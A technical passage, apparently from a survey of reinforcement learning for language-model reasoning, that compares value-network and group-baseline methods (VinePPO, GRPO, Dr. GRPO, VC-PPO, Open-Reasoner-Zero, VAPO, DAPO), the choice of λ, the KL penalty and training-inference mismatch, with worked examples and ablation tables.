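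They trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and GSM8K, with solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. They tuned PPO carefully, and 1 was again the best of the λ values they tried between 0.95 and 1. For the 7B model on MATH, they checked the value network in three ways.

- **Accuracy:** The share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65 percent.
- **Ranking:** Given five possible next steps, the network picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training.
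- **Position:** The error grew toward the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that the network memorized openings, which resemble the training data, and could not generalize to the more varied later steps.

Yet the network's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained value network. These results are compatible because a network can have high explained variance by separating promising solutions from hopeless ones, but ranking next steps depends on much smaller differences.

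VinePPO replaces the value network with more sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy generates nine extra completions, and their average reward is the value estimate. A step's advantage is the value estimate after the step minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets the same advantage. This is the one-step error that GAE gives at λ = 0. The nine-sample averages are noisy but unbiased. The policy does not train on the extra completions.

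In one example, the model has to find the vertex of a parabola and writes an eight-step solution. The two steps that complete the square raise the estimated chance of success by 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six have an advantage of 0. GRPO would have given all eight the same advantage. In another example, two harmless steps in adding fractions received advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, which could easily be noise with only nine samples.

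VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90 percent of the time. Many of these must have been easy cases, where the solution was almost sure to succeed or fail. If the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates possible with nine samples are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss by more than 0.05. The value network had the same easy cases and still did worse.

VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both datasets, with a larger lead on MATH. The table compares its computational requirements with PPO's.

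| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Reduction in time needed | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold |

(The average step times imply a time saving closer to 1.9-fold for the smaller model.) VinePPO also saves the 112 gigabytes of memory that a 7B value network and its optimizer take up. But the extra completions would take far more compute for solutions of 30,000 tokens than for the short ones tested.

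VinePPO changed both the value estimates and the advantage formula, since PPO ran with λ = 1 while VinePPO compares the values of neighboring states. The VinePPO paper attributes the gain to better value estimates, the only change it reports. A bad value network does not bias the gradient at λ = 1, so PPO probably did worse because its gradient estimates were noisier.

### Was the training at fault?

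VinePPO shows that these value networks were poor, but not that every value network must be. Defenders of PPO blamed how people trained them. When no reward model is available, the value network usually starts as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer, and has to learn to predict success while the policy is already changing. Ai2's developers had offered a similar explanation for PPO's weaker result on OLMo 2. Three projects from 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero, VC-PPO and VAPO, kept the value network and used it differently.

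Kazemnejad and colleagues cite the high explained variance as evidence against this reply. This evidence is weak because their own ranking test shows that a network can have high explained variance and still be nearly useless for choosing between steps. DeepSeek's λ test partly supports the reply, since changing one setting closed most of the gap. In early 2025, though, most groups avoided the problem. Interconnects observed that people were moving to estimating the advantage directly "because value functions are hard".

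### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues soon criticized GRPO's replacement for the value network because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. PPO implementations often normalize advantages too, but they usually divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch, while GRPO computes a separate one for each question.

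If a policy solves a question with probability $p$, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 for a question it solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 1 percent of the time. Compared with plain policy gradient, dividing the advantage by this standard deviation increases the harder question's weight relative to the easier one by a factor of about five.

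*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a more exact result for large groups. Apart from clipping, GRPO behaves like leave-one-out training that maximizes

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead of $p$. Raising the success rate on a question from 50 to 60 percent increases this quantity by 0.20. Raising it from 90 to 100 percent increases it by 0.64, although both changes add the same amount to average accuracy.

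Dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages in lopsided groups relative to those in evenly split ones, but they remain smaller on average. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 and each correct answer's is 0.38. The average size is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Without the division, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, overstates the effect by saying that groups split seven to one get larger advantages than evenly split ones, which in this example is true only of the wrong answer.

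This is a bias if the goal is the highest average accuracy, but a developer might want rare successes on hard questions to count for more.

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which drops both the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length. With it, they trained a 7B model to 43.3 percent on the 2024 AIME in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Its main benefit over GRPO was shorter wrong answers, while reasoning performance stayed about the same. Because they removed both divisions together, it is hard to tell from this result how much harm dividing by the standard deviation does by itself.

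Without the division, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that for a group of $G$ responses this equals the leave-one-out advantage times $(G-1)/G$. In the group of four above, the advantage of 0.5 is three quarters of the leave-one-out advantage of 0.667. This constant factor has much the same effect as a small change in the learning rate, so Dr. GRPO's baseline is in practice the one Ahmadian and colleagues had proposed for preference training.

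## Open-Reasoner-Zero, VC-PPO and VAPO: value networks on long answers

PPO's usual settings for preference training failed badly on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (CoT means chain of thought), Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used them to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. The model's answers shrank soon after training began, and it ended up solving 5.6 percent of AIME problems. A model trained with GRPO under the same conditions solved 35.8 percent.

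The team blamed a λ of 0.95 and a value network that started as a copy of a reward model, both part of OpenAI's 2020 summarization recipe.

### How the final reward fades

GAE multiplies the one-step error $n$ tokens ahead by $\lambda^n$. The reward from checking an answer arrives only after the last token, so $\lambda^n is its direct weight in the advantage of a token $n$ positions earlier. With λ at 0.95, that weight is 0.085 at 48 tokens, the length of the longest summaries in 2020, and about 7 × 10⁻¹² at 500 tokens. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, it is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent, and reasoning models often write answers several times that long.

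Everything else in the advantage comes from the value network. Far from the end of an answer, GAE at λ = 0.95 amounts to a weighted average of the network's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, minus its current prediction. This would work well if the network were accurate, because its predictions would drop as soon as the answer went wrong.

But the usual settings also make it hard for the value network to become accurate. Its training target, the GAE advantage plus its old prediction, contains the same tiny share of the real reward. At a token 500 positions from the end, the network therefore trains almost entirely on its own later predictions. The effect of the reward has to spread backward from the end of the answer over many updates. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, some of what it learns near the end may carry over to earlier tokens, but the targets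 there contain too little of the real reward to correct the predictions much if it doesn't.

### Why the answers got shorter

Yuan and colleagues plotted the predictions of a value network copied from a reward model, which tends to give unfinished responses low scores. The predictions rose toward the end of the answer, and earlier tokens had advantages with a larger upward bias. Because the answer checker did not reward or penalize length, the team concluded that these advantages had led the policy to favor early tokens and write shorter answers.

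The effect depends on how the bias affects the choice between stopping and continuing. Position alone cannot explain it, because a bias that is the same for every possible next token acts like a baseline and cancels out on average.

Suppose the value network predicts −4 at some point in an answer, and its predictions would rise steadily to 1 over the next 5,000 tokens. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, as in these experiments. If the policy stops here with a wrong answer, the end token's advantage is −1 − (−4) = 3. If it continues, each token raises the prediction by 0.001, and at λ = 0.95 these increases give the next token an advantage of only 0.02, even if the final answer is correct. PPO would therefore reinforce stopping with a wrong answer much more strongly than continuing.

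With λ at 1, continuing to a correct answer would have an advantage of 5, so the policy would learn to prefer it. The poor starting point is so harmful because, with λ at 0.95, the actual outcome has little effect on the advantage.

### Value pretraining

Yuan and colleagues called their repaired version VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO. It trains the value network before the policy starts to change:

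1. A fixed policy, such as the supervised model, generates responses.
2. The value network learns from them with λ = 1, so its target at every token is the final reward.
3. When the value loss and explained variance stop improving, the team saves the network and starts PPO from it.

The value loss fell quickly at first, then more slowly. The team thinks the early drop came from matching the range of the rewards, and the later decline from learning which tokens help. Answer length no longer collapsed with a pretrained value network.

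The best amount of pretraining is less clear. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on AIME was 20.6 percent with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. The team suspected that pretraining beyond 100 steps caused overfitting. But the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts did not fall between 100 and 150 pretraining steps, and neither did the score on Codeforces programming problems. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, barely changed.

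A value network pretrained only on the starting policy's responses can learn to predict that long answers nearly always fail. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 35 billion parameters and found that only 5.0 percent of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8 percent after 1,600 gradient steps of training. When they instead pretrained the value network on responses from policies of different strengths, its early predictions improved, and the policy learned faster and reached a higher final score. The two pretraining datasets also differed in size, so broader coverage may not fully explain these improvements.

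They also found a problem with gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size. The new value head had only 2,048 weights, but it accounted for more than 99 percent of the gradient's squared size during the first ten updates. With the common limit of 1, clipping shrank 99.7 percent of updates, including the much smaller gradients for the rest of the network. Raising the limit to 10 reduced the share of clipped updates to 12.5 percent. The final value loss was about the same with both limits, so the practical benefit of raising it is uncertain.

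Some recipes do not pretrain the value network. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) saw no benefit from pretraining it in a test on 1,460 problems that their starting model could already solve, though they did pretrain it in their larger experiments.

### A separate λ for each network

VC-PPO's other fix, decoupled GAE, uses λ = 1 for the value network's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The final reward then counts in full in the value target at every token. This makes the targets noisier, but Yuan and colleagues argue that noise does less harm to the value network, which learns by regression, than to a policy gradient.

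The table shows their results for different values of the policy's λ, with AIME and GPQA scores in percent. The value network's λ was 1 throughout.

| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, any of 32 correct | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

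The policy scored low at λ = 1, where every token receives the full final reward. It learned more at λ = 0.99, even though the reward's direct weight 1,000 tokens away is then only 0.00004. It must have learned mainly from the value network's predictions, so those predictions contained useful information about unfinished answers. In the VinePPO tests, the value network had ranked possible next steps about as well as chance for most of training. The contrast is good evidence that training methods were part of the problem.

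The paper's main ablation, which removes parts of the method to measure their effect, is harder to interpret. The AIME score is 5.6 percent for ordinary PPO, 29.4 percent for VC-PPO without decoupled GAE, and 41.9 percent for the full method. The AIME and GPQA scores without decoupling are identical to those in the last column above, so that run probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the 12.5-point difference measures only the benefit of lowering the policy's λ, not that of raising the value network's λ from 0.95 to 1.

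Qi and colleagues later tested the value network's λ separately, raising it from 0.99 to 1 while keeping the policy's at 0.99. This made training faster and more stable. They also found that explained variance can be misleading. With the value network's λ at 0.99, explained variance rose quickly to almost 1 because the network's targets consisted largely of its own predictions, but the policy's training remained unstable.

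When λ is below 1, the policy's GAE includes value predictions for later tokens, and errors in them bias the gradient. Decoupling reduces these errors by giving the value network better targets. Yuan and colleagues also claim that any value function can be used in the policy's GAE without adding bias, but their derivation shows only that subtracting the current token's prediction adds no bias.

With a longer limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 48.8 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 38.9 percent for GRPO. The lead was mostly confined to competition mathematics, which made up most of the training data. GRPO scored slightly higher on GPQA, 49.4 to 48.8, and the two were almost equal on Codeforces.

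### Open-Reasoner-Zero: λ = 1 for both networks

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used a simpler method, with both λ and γ set to 1. They trained the Qwen2.5 base models without a supervised stage, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for correct formatting, which the models quickly learned anyway.

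With these settings, each token's advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the value prediction, and the value network's target is $R$ at every token.

Errors in the value network do not bias the policy gradient at λ = 1, so the network can learn while the policy trains. Hu and colleagues started it as a copy of the base model with a randomly initialized value head, rather than from a reward model, and did not pretrain it before training the policy.

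| Setting | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|
| Responses per batch | 8,192 (64 for each of 128 problems) |
| Policy updates per batch | 1 |
| Value network updates per batch | 12 |
| Learning rates | 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the policy, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the value network |
| Clip range | 0.2 |
| Advantages | Whitened over the batch |

With only one policy update per batch, clipping never takes effect, so the method is the plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. Hu and colleagues call it "vanilla PPO", but it has neither the bootstrapping nor the active clipping of the earlier recipes.

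The largest model trained for 1,100 steps on about 129,000 problems. It then trained for another 100 steps on about 13,000 of them that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. Training on a more varied set of 57,000 problems kept producing gains, while training on the 7,500 problems from MATH soon stopped helping.

DeepSeek had trained the same base model with GRPO, also without a supervised stage. The table gives accuracy in percent.

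| | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.5 | 55.0 |

These results are practically equal. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of 1.1 points is about a third of a problem. Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth as many training steps, but steps can differ greatly in size. Their 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million responses. If DeepSeek used the same batch size for the Qwen model as for R1-Zero, 512 responses per step, Open-Reasoner-Zero needed more responses than DeepSeek's run.

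The training also improved results outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the base model's accuracy rose from 55.1 to 74.4 percent. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 69.2 percent.

The team compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.95. With λ at 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response lengths became unstable. Setting γ below 1 made answers shorter because it discounts the reward more for longer answers. The 7-billion-parameter model also did best with no KL penalty, although ReFT's policy had collapsed without one.

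### What the value network learned about repetition

Hu and colleagues also compared PPO with GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. After about 240 steps, GRPO's reward became unstable, and its responses turned into repetitive text that ran up to the length limit. PPO remained stable for all of the roughly 400 steps in the comparison. The team attributes PPO's stability to its value network, which had learned to predict lower rewards for repetitive text, and argues that this made the advantages more reliable.

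The low predictions are evidence that the network had learned something about the content of an answer, not just the difficulty of the problem. How they prevent repetition is less obvious. Suppose a failed answer has a predicted value of 0.6 until it begins to repeat itself, and 0.05 after that. The formula $R - V$ gives an advantage of −0.6 to every token before the repetition, including the one that starts it, and −0.05 to the tokens inside it. Recognizing the repetition therefore reduces the penalty on the repeated text.

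The lower values could still help by concentrating the update on the text that led into the loop. Much of that text also occurs in successful answers, where its advantages are positive, so over many responses the updates mainly lower the probability of the tokens that start loops. But GRPO also normalizes rewards differently from this version of PPO, so the comparison does not prove that the value network prevented the collapse.

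### VAPO: a λ that depends on length

In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance returned to bootstrapping. They kept both value pretraining and decoupled GAE, and made five further changes. Two of these, a higher upper clip limit and a loss that weights all tokens equally, came from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that ByteDance had published a month earlier.

One of the new changes was to adjust the policy's λ to the length of the answer. GAE's weights add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 at λ = 0.95 whether an answer has 200 tokens or 20,000. VAPO makes this sum a fixed share α of the length $l$:

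$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

The team set α to 0.05. For a 500-token answer, $\alpha l$ is 25 and λ is 0.96. For a 10,000-token answer, $\alpha l$ is 500 and λ is 0.998. In both cases the weights fall to about 37 percent over 5 percent of the answer's length.

The fading reward was one reason for this change, but the formula does not restore the reward at the start of an answer. Wei and colleagues show that the reward's direct weight at the first token of a long answer is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$. With α at 0.05, the weight is 2 × 10⁻⁹ at the first token and still only 0.00005 halfway through the answer. The change mainly makes each advantage depend on more of the value network's later predictions.

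The table compares the weight of the final reward at the first token under different settings.

| Policy's λ | 500-token answer | 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Below 10⁻¹¹ | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | Practically 0 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.05 (*VAPO*) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 (Qi and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 1.5 (Shen and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
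| 1 (Hu and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |

The two 2026 recipes use VAPO's formula with a much larger α. At α = 0.4, the final reward has about as much direct weight for the first token of an answer of any length as it had for the first token of a 48-token summary in 2020.

### Imitating correct answers

On hard problems most responses are wrong, and learning from failures alone is slow. VAPO therefore adds an ordinary supervised loss on the policy's own correct answers:

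$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - 0.1 \times \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{t \in \text{correct}} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of tokens in the batch's correct answers. InstructGPT had added a similar term for web text. Here the term resembles expert iteration, which also trains on the model's own successes, but it runs alongside PPO.

Because the extra loss averages only over correct answers, it affects each of their tokens most when successes are rare. PPO's loss averages over all $N$ tokens in the batch, of which $N_c$ belong to correct answers. Before the policy has changed, the extra loss is therefore equivalent to adding $0.1 \times N/N_c$ to the advantage of every token in a correct answer. This adds 0.2 if half the tokens belong to correct answers, and 1 if a tenth do. Clipping does not limit the extra loss, and the value network's predictions do not affect it.

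VAPO's last change was to sample 16 responses to each of 512 problems instead of one response to each of 8,192. The team found that the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same problem improved learning, even though a value network can supply a baseline without several responses per problem.

### VAPO's results and ablations

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B and reported the average accuracy over 32 attempts at the 2024 AIME. The full recipe scored 60.4 percent in April 2025, the best published result for this base model at the time. The team then removed each change in turn.

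| Version | AIME 2024 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 | – |
| Without value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33 | 27 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 | 15 |
| Without the wider upper clip limit | 46 | 14 |
| Without equal weight for all tokens | 53 | 7 |
| Without the loss on correct answers | 54 | 6 |
| Without several responses per problem | 55 | 5 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 | |
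| DeepSeek's GRPO run | 47 | |
| DAPO | 50 | |

The losses add up to 123 points, but the whole recipe gained only 55 over ordinary PPO. The changes therefore depend on one another, and no row measures what a change would contribute by itself. Value pretraining looks indispensable here partly because the value network started from a reward model. Open-Reasoner-Zero did not start its value network from a reward model and used λ = 1, and it trained well without value pretraining.

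The full recipe peaked at 60 to 61 in three runs, which is good evidence that it was reliable. The paper reports no comparable repeats for the ablations, so the smaller losses are less certain, since 5 points on a 30-problem exam is one and a half problems.

VAPO matched DAPO's score with about 60 percent of DAPO's gradient steps and finished training within 5,000 steps. At 512 responses per step, that is about 2.6 million responses, roughly a quarter as many as Open-Reasoner-Zero used. The absolute scores are now useful mainly for comparing these methods on one base model. In October 2026, Shen and colleagues reported 93.1 percent on the same exam for a 35-billion-parameter model that started out much stronger.

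### Does λ = 1 reduce the value network to a baseline?

Mathematically, a better value network can then reduce the noise in the gradient, but it cannot change the direction in which the policy moves on average.

The value network's baseline can still be better than a group average, because it changes as an answer develops. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the prediction rose when the model listed the candidate values and again when it identified the term the problem asked for. But Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled 64 responses per problem, enough to estimate the policy's success rate with a standard error of at most about 0.06. The value network could therefore add little beyond tracking changes within an answer, which may be why the final scores were so close to those of DeepSeek's GRPO run.

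Bootstrapping makes the advantage estimates depend more on the value network. In the example of the repetitive answer, λ = 0 would give the token that started the repetition an advantage of −0.55 and the tokens before it about 0, assuming the value predictions had been steady until then. A single failed response would then be enough to locate the mistake, whereas λ = 1 requires many responses to distinguish the harmful token from the harmless ones. If the value network is wrong, however, bootstrapping penalizes the wrong tokens.

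This helps explain why the two sets of λ tests disagree. Hu and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked better than 0.95, and Yuan and colleagues found the reverse. The Open-Reasoner-Zero runs had no pretrained value network and appear to have used the same λ for the policy and value networks, so lowering it would also have damaged the value network's targets. Yuan and colleagues had fixed both problems before they varied the policy's λ. Batch size may also have mattered, since averaging over 8,192 responses per update removes much of the noise that comes with λ = 1.

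*VAPO* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero as only comparable to methods without a value network, but it does not show that bootstrapping caused its 12-point lead. The recipes also differed in data, clip limits and losses, and no ablation changed only the policy's λ to 1. The closest comparison is in VC-PPO's table, which reports 41.9 percent at λ = 0.99 and 29.4 percent at λ = 1.

The best λ may be just below 1. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) improved the reward on a collection of reasoning puzzles by lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888. At that value, the first token of an 8,192-token answer still receives 40 percent of the final reward directly.

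## DAPO and after: the clip, the KL penalty and loss averaging

The choice of λ matters only in recipes with a value network. Every recipe also has to limit how far one batch can move the policy, average the loss over tokens, and keep or drop the KL penalty. In early 2025, many groups copied all three choices from GRPO, whose limit, the clip, came from PPO. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University did this with Qwen2.5-32B, the model solved 30 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 47 percent for DeepSeek's GRPO run on the same base model. They suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper.

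Their own paper, *DAPO* (2025), describes how they reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. Qiying Yu led the project. DAPO stands for decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization. Each row of the table adds one change to the version above it.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | – |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Wider upper clip limit | 38 | 2 |
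| Gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 | 3 |
| Equal weight for all tokens | 42 | 1 |
| Skipping prompts with uniform results | 50 | 8 |

The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are added. In the VAPO ablations, removing the wider clip limit lowered the score by 14 points and removing equal token weights lowered it by 7, compared with gains of 2 and 1 from adding them in DAPO. The smallest gains could also be noise.

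### A wider upper clip limit

In the DAPO team's first runs, the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is, fell quickly. Responses to the same prompt became nearly identical, leaving few differences to learn from. The team attributed the drop in entropy to the upper clip limit.

With the usual clip range of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches that point at 0.012. One that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the clip never limits its increase. Common tokens can therefore become almost certain within one batch, while rare tokens, including those that would start a new line of reasoning, can gain very little. The tokens that hit the upper limit had low probabilities, below 0.2 on average.

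DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The rare token, which starts at 0.01, can now reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. The difference is small, but it compounds. If the token's probability rose exactly to the limit each time, it would take 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one. The team left the lower limit at 0.8 because they expected that lowering it would push rare tokens toward zero.

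### Uniform groups and overlong answers

A group in which every response earns the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal, and such groups become common as the policy improves. At a success rate of 95 percent, all 16 responses in a group are correct 44 percent of the time. DAPO keeps sampling until it has 512 prompts with both right and wrong answers. This filter mainly keeps the number of useful prompts constant. It requires more sampling, but the team found that training time barely changed, because the slowest responses dominate generation time and training needed fewer steps. The filter is less necessary with a value network, because a correct answer still has an advantage of 0.05 when the network predicts 0.95.

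Answers that reach the length limit are cut off before they give a result, so the checker marks them wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Leaving them out of the loss raised the benchmark score by 6 points. The team then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through this range, earns 0.5.

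The team also made answers easier to check by rewriting the questions so that every answer is an integer. For a problem whose answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, the new version asks for the sum of the three numbers in that answer, 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

### Averaging the loss over tokens

GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens of each response, then averages over responses. Suppose two wrong answers, one with 500 tokens and one with 5,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.002, and each token in the long one gets −0.0002. The longer a wrong answer is, the less training discourages each of its tokens. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones.

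Liu and colleagues identified this length bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It could explain part of the growth in response length in R1-Zero and its imitators, which many researchers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, the paper's version without this division, largely prevented that.

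The bias predates GRPO. PPO's objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, sums the per-token terms of a response without dividing by its length, but all five open-source PPO implementations they examined did divide, including TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where text is packed into sequences of equal length and dividing by the length changes only the scale of the loss.

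*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias in GRPO and in a simpler method based on supervised training. With the simpler method, models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than models trained only on right ones. This fits the explanation that training on wrong answers pushes models toward longer responses.

DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in a group, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum length. Both give equal weight to every token in a group's responses, but only Dr. GRPO does so across questions. Under DAPO's formula, a token in a group of 160,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in a group of 16,000. The DAPO team wanted long, good answers to influence training more and repetitive or garbled ones to be discouraged more strongly. Their change gained only one point, but response length and entropy grew more steadily.

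### For and against the KL penalty

DAPO also drops the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that this should be safe when a checker supplies the reward. The penalty keeps the policy where a learned reward model's scores are reliable, but a checker applies the same test however far the policy has drifted. Dropping the penalty also removes the need for a reference model. *DAPO* adds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so there is no reason to restrict it.

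When the penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO, long answers make the conflict worse. OpenAI's 2020 summarization policy drifted by about 0.4 nats per token. At a β of 0.05, this subtracted about 1 point from the reward for a 48-token summary. The same drift per token would subtract 200 points over a 10,000-token answer, when the reward for a correct answer is only 1. GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, so it does not grow with length in this way.

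Several later recipes also omit the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing it. The company Prime Intellect left it out of the objective for INTELLECT-3, a reasoning model with more than 100 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues left it out of the objective they used to compare PPO with GRPO in 2026.

The evidence for keeping the KL penalty comes mostly from the 2024 models with shorter answers. Training collapsed without the penalty in ReFT and in Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, and Tülu 3's benchmark scores dropped as the policy drifted. Tülu 3.1 and R1-Zero, both from 2025, kept a weak penalty. Their results show that strong reasoning is possible with a weak penalty, but not that the penalty was necessary.

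Part of the disagreement is about what training has to preserve. The DAPO team did not report a run that tested the KL penalty separately, and they evaluated their model only on the AIME, so they could not have noticed a loss of other abilities like the one in Tülu 3. Such a loss may not matter for a model that only needs to do mathematics, but Ai2 was training a general chat model. In the 2024 collapses, accuracy fell on the trained task itself, so they need another explanation, such as the odd solution style that Havrilla and colleagues suspected.

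Checking answers exactly does not prevent overfitting either. The DAPO team found that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on new ones.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

The clip is supposed to compare the current policy with the one that generated the batch. In most systems, however, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses, and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Given the same weights and text, the two engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

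*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order of additions. The order matters because computers round the result of each addition. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

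The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences of up to 1.0 for extreme tokens, where one engine gives a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. Huang and colleagues had switched off dropout so that every ratio would start at 1, but with two engines, ratios can differ from 1 before the first update.

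*QaRL* (2026) separates this mismatch from the change due to learning. Suppose the inference engine drew a token with probability 0.20, and the training engine gives it 0.25 with the same weights and 0.30 after some updates. The mismatch is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, and the change due to learning is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. Their product, 1.5, is the ratio between the token's probability under the current policy and the probability with which it was drawn. Many programs recompute the old probabilities in the training engine and apply the clip only to the change due to learning (1.2), while others apply it to the product (1.5).

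The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. A small numerical difference can change which experts process a token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this as the main source of instability in such models. It proposes rollout routing replay, which makes the training engine use the same experts as the inference engine did. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Ant Group, found that the mismatch was visible before training, varied more at later positions in a response, and grew during training until runs crashed.

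Better numerical agreement helps with any model. Engineers can use code whose results do not depend on how many responses it processes together, or train in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding than bfloat16. Truncated importance sampling instead corrects the gradient. It multiplies each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio, up to a cap, so that tokens the inference engine drew too often count for less. This correction is incomplete because it adjusts for the probability of the next token but not for the probability of having reached that point in the text.

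No single correction works best everywhere. In experiments in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method called score centering worked best alone when the inference engine used low-precision weights, but worked better combined with importance sampling when the engine received new weights only every 64 steps. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that importance-sampling corrections sometimes only postponed a collapse, and proposes a learning-rate schedule instead.

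### IcePop: leaving out the tokens that disagree

Zhao and colleagues argued that importance sampling may stop improving benchmark scores as training continues. Their method, IcePop, keeps PPO's clip but leaves a token out of the update when its mismatch ratio falls outside a set range. Ant Group used IcePop to train Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter model described in *Every Step Evolves* (2025). According to Zhao and colleagues, GLM-5 and ERNIE-4.5-VL were also trained with IcePop.

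INTELLECT-3 uses a simpler version that drops PPO's clip. Let $k$ be the token's current probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine when it was drawn. The objective averages $M(k)\,\hat{A}$ over all tokens in the batch, where

$$M(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } 0.5 \le k \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

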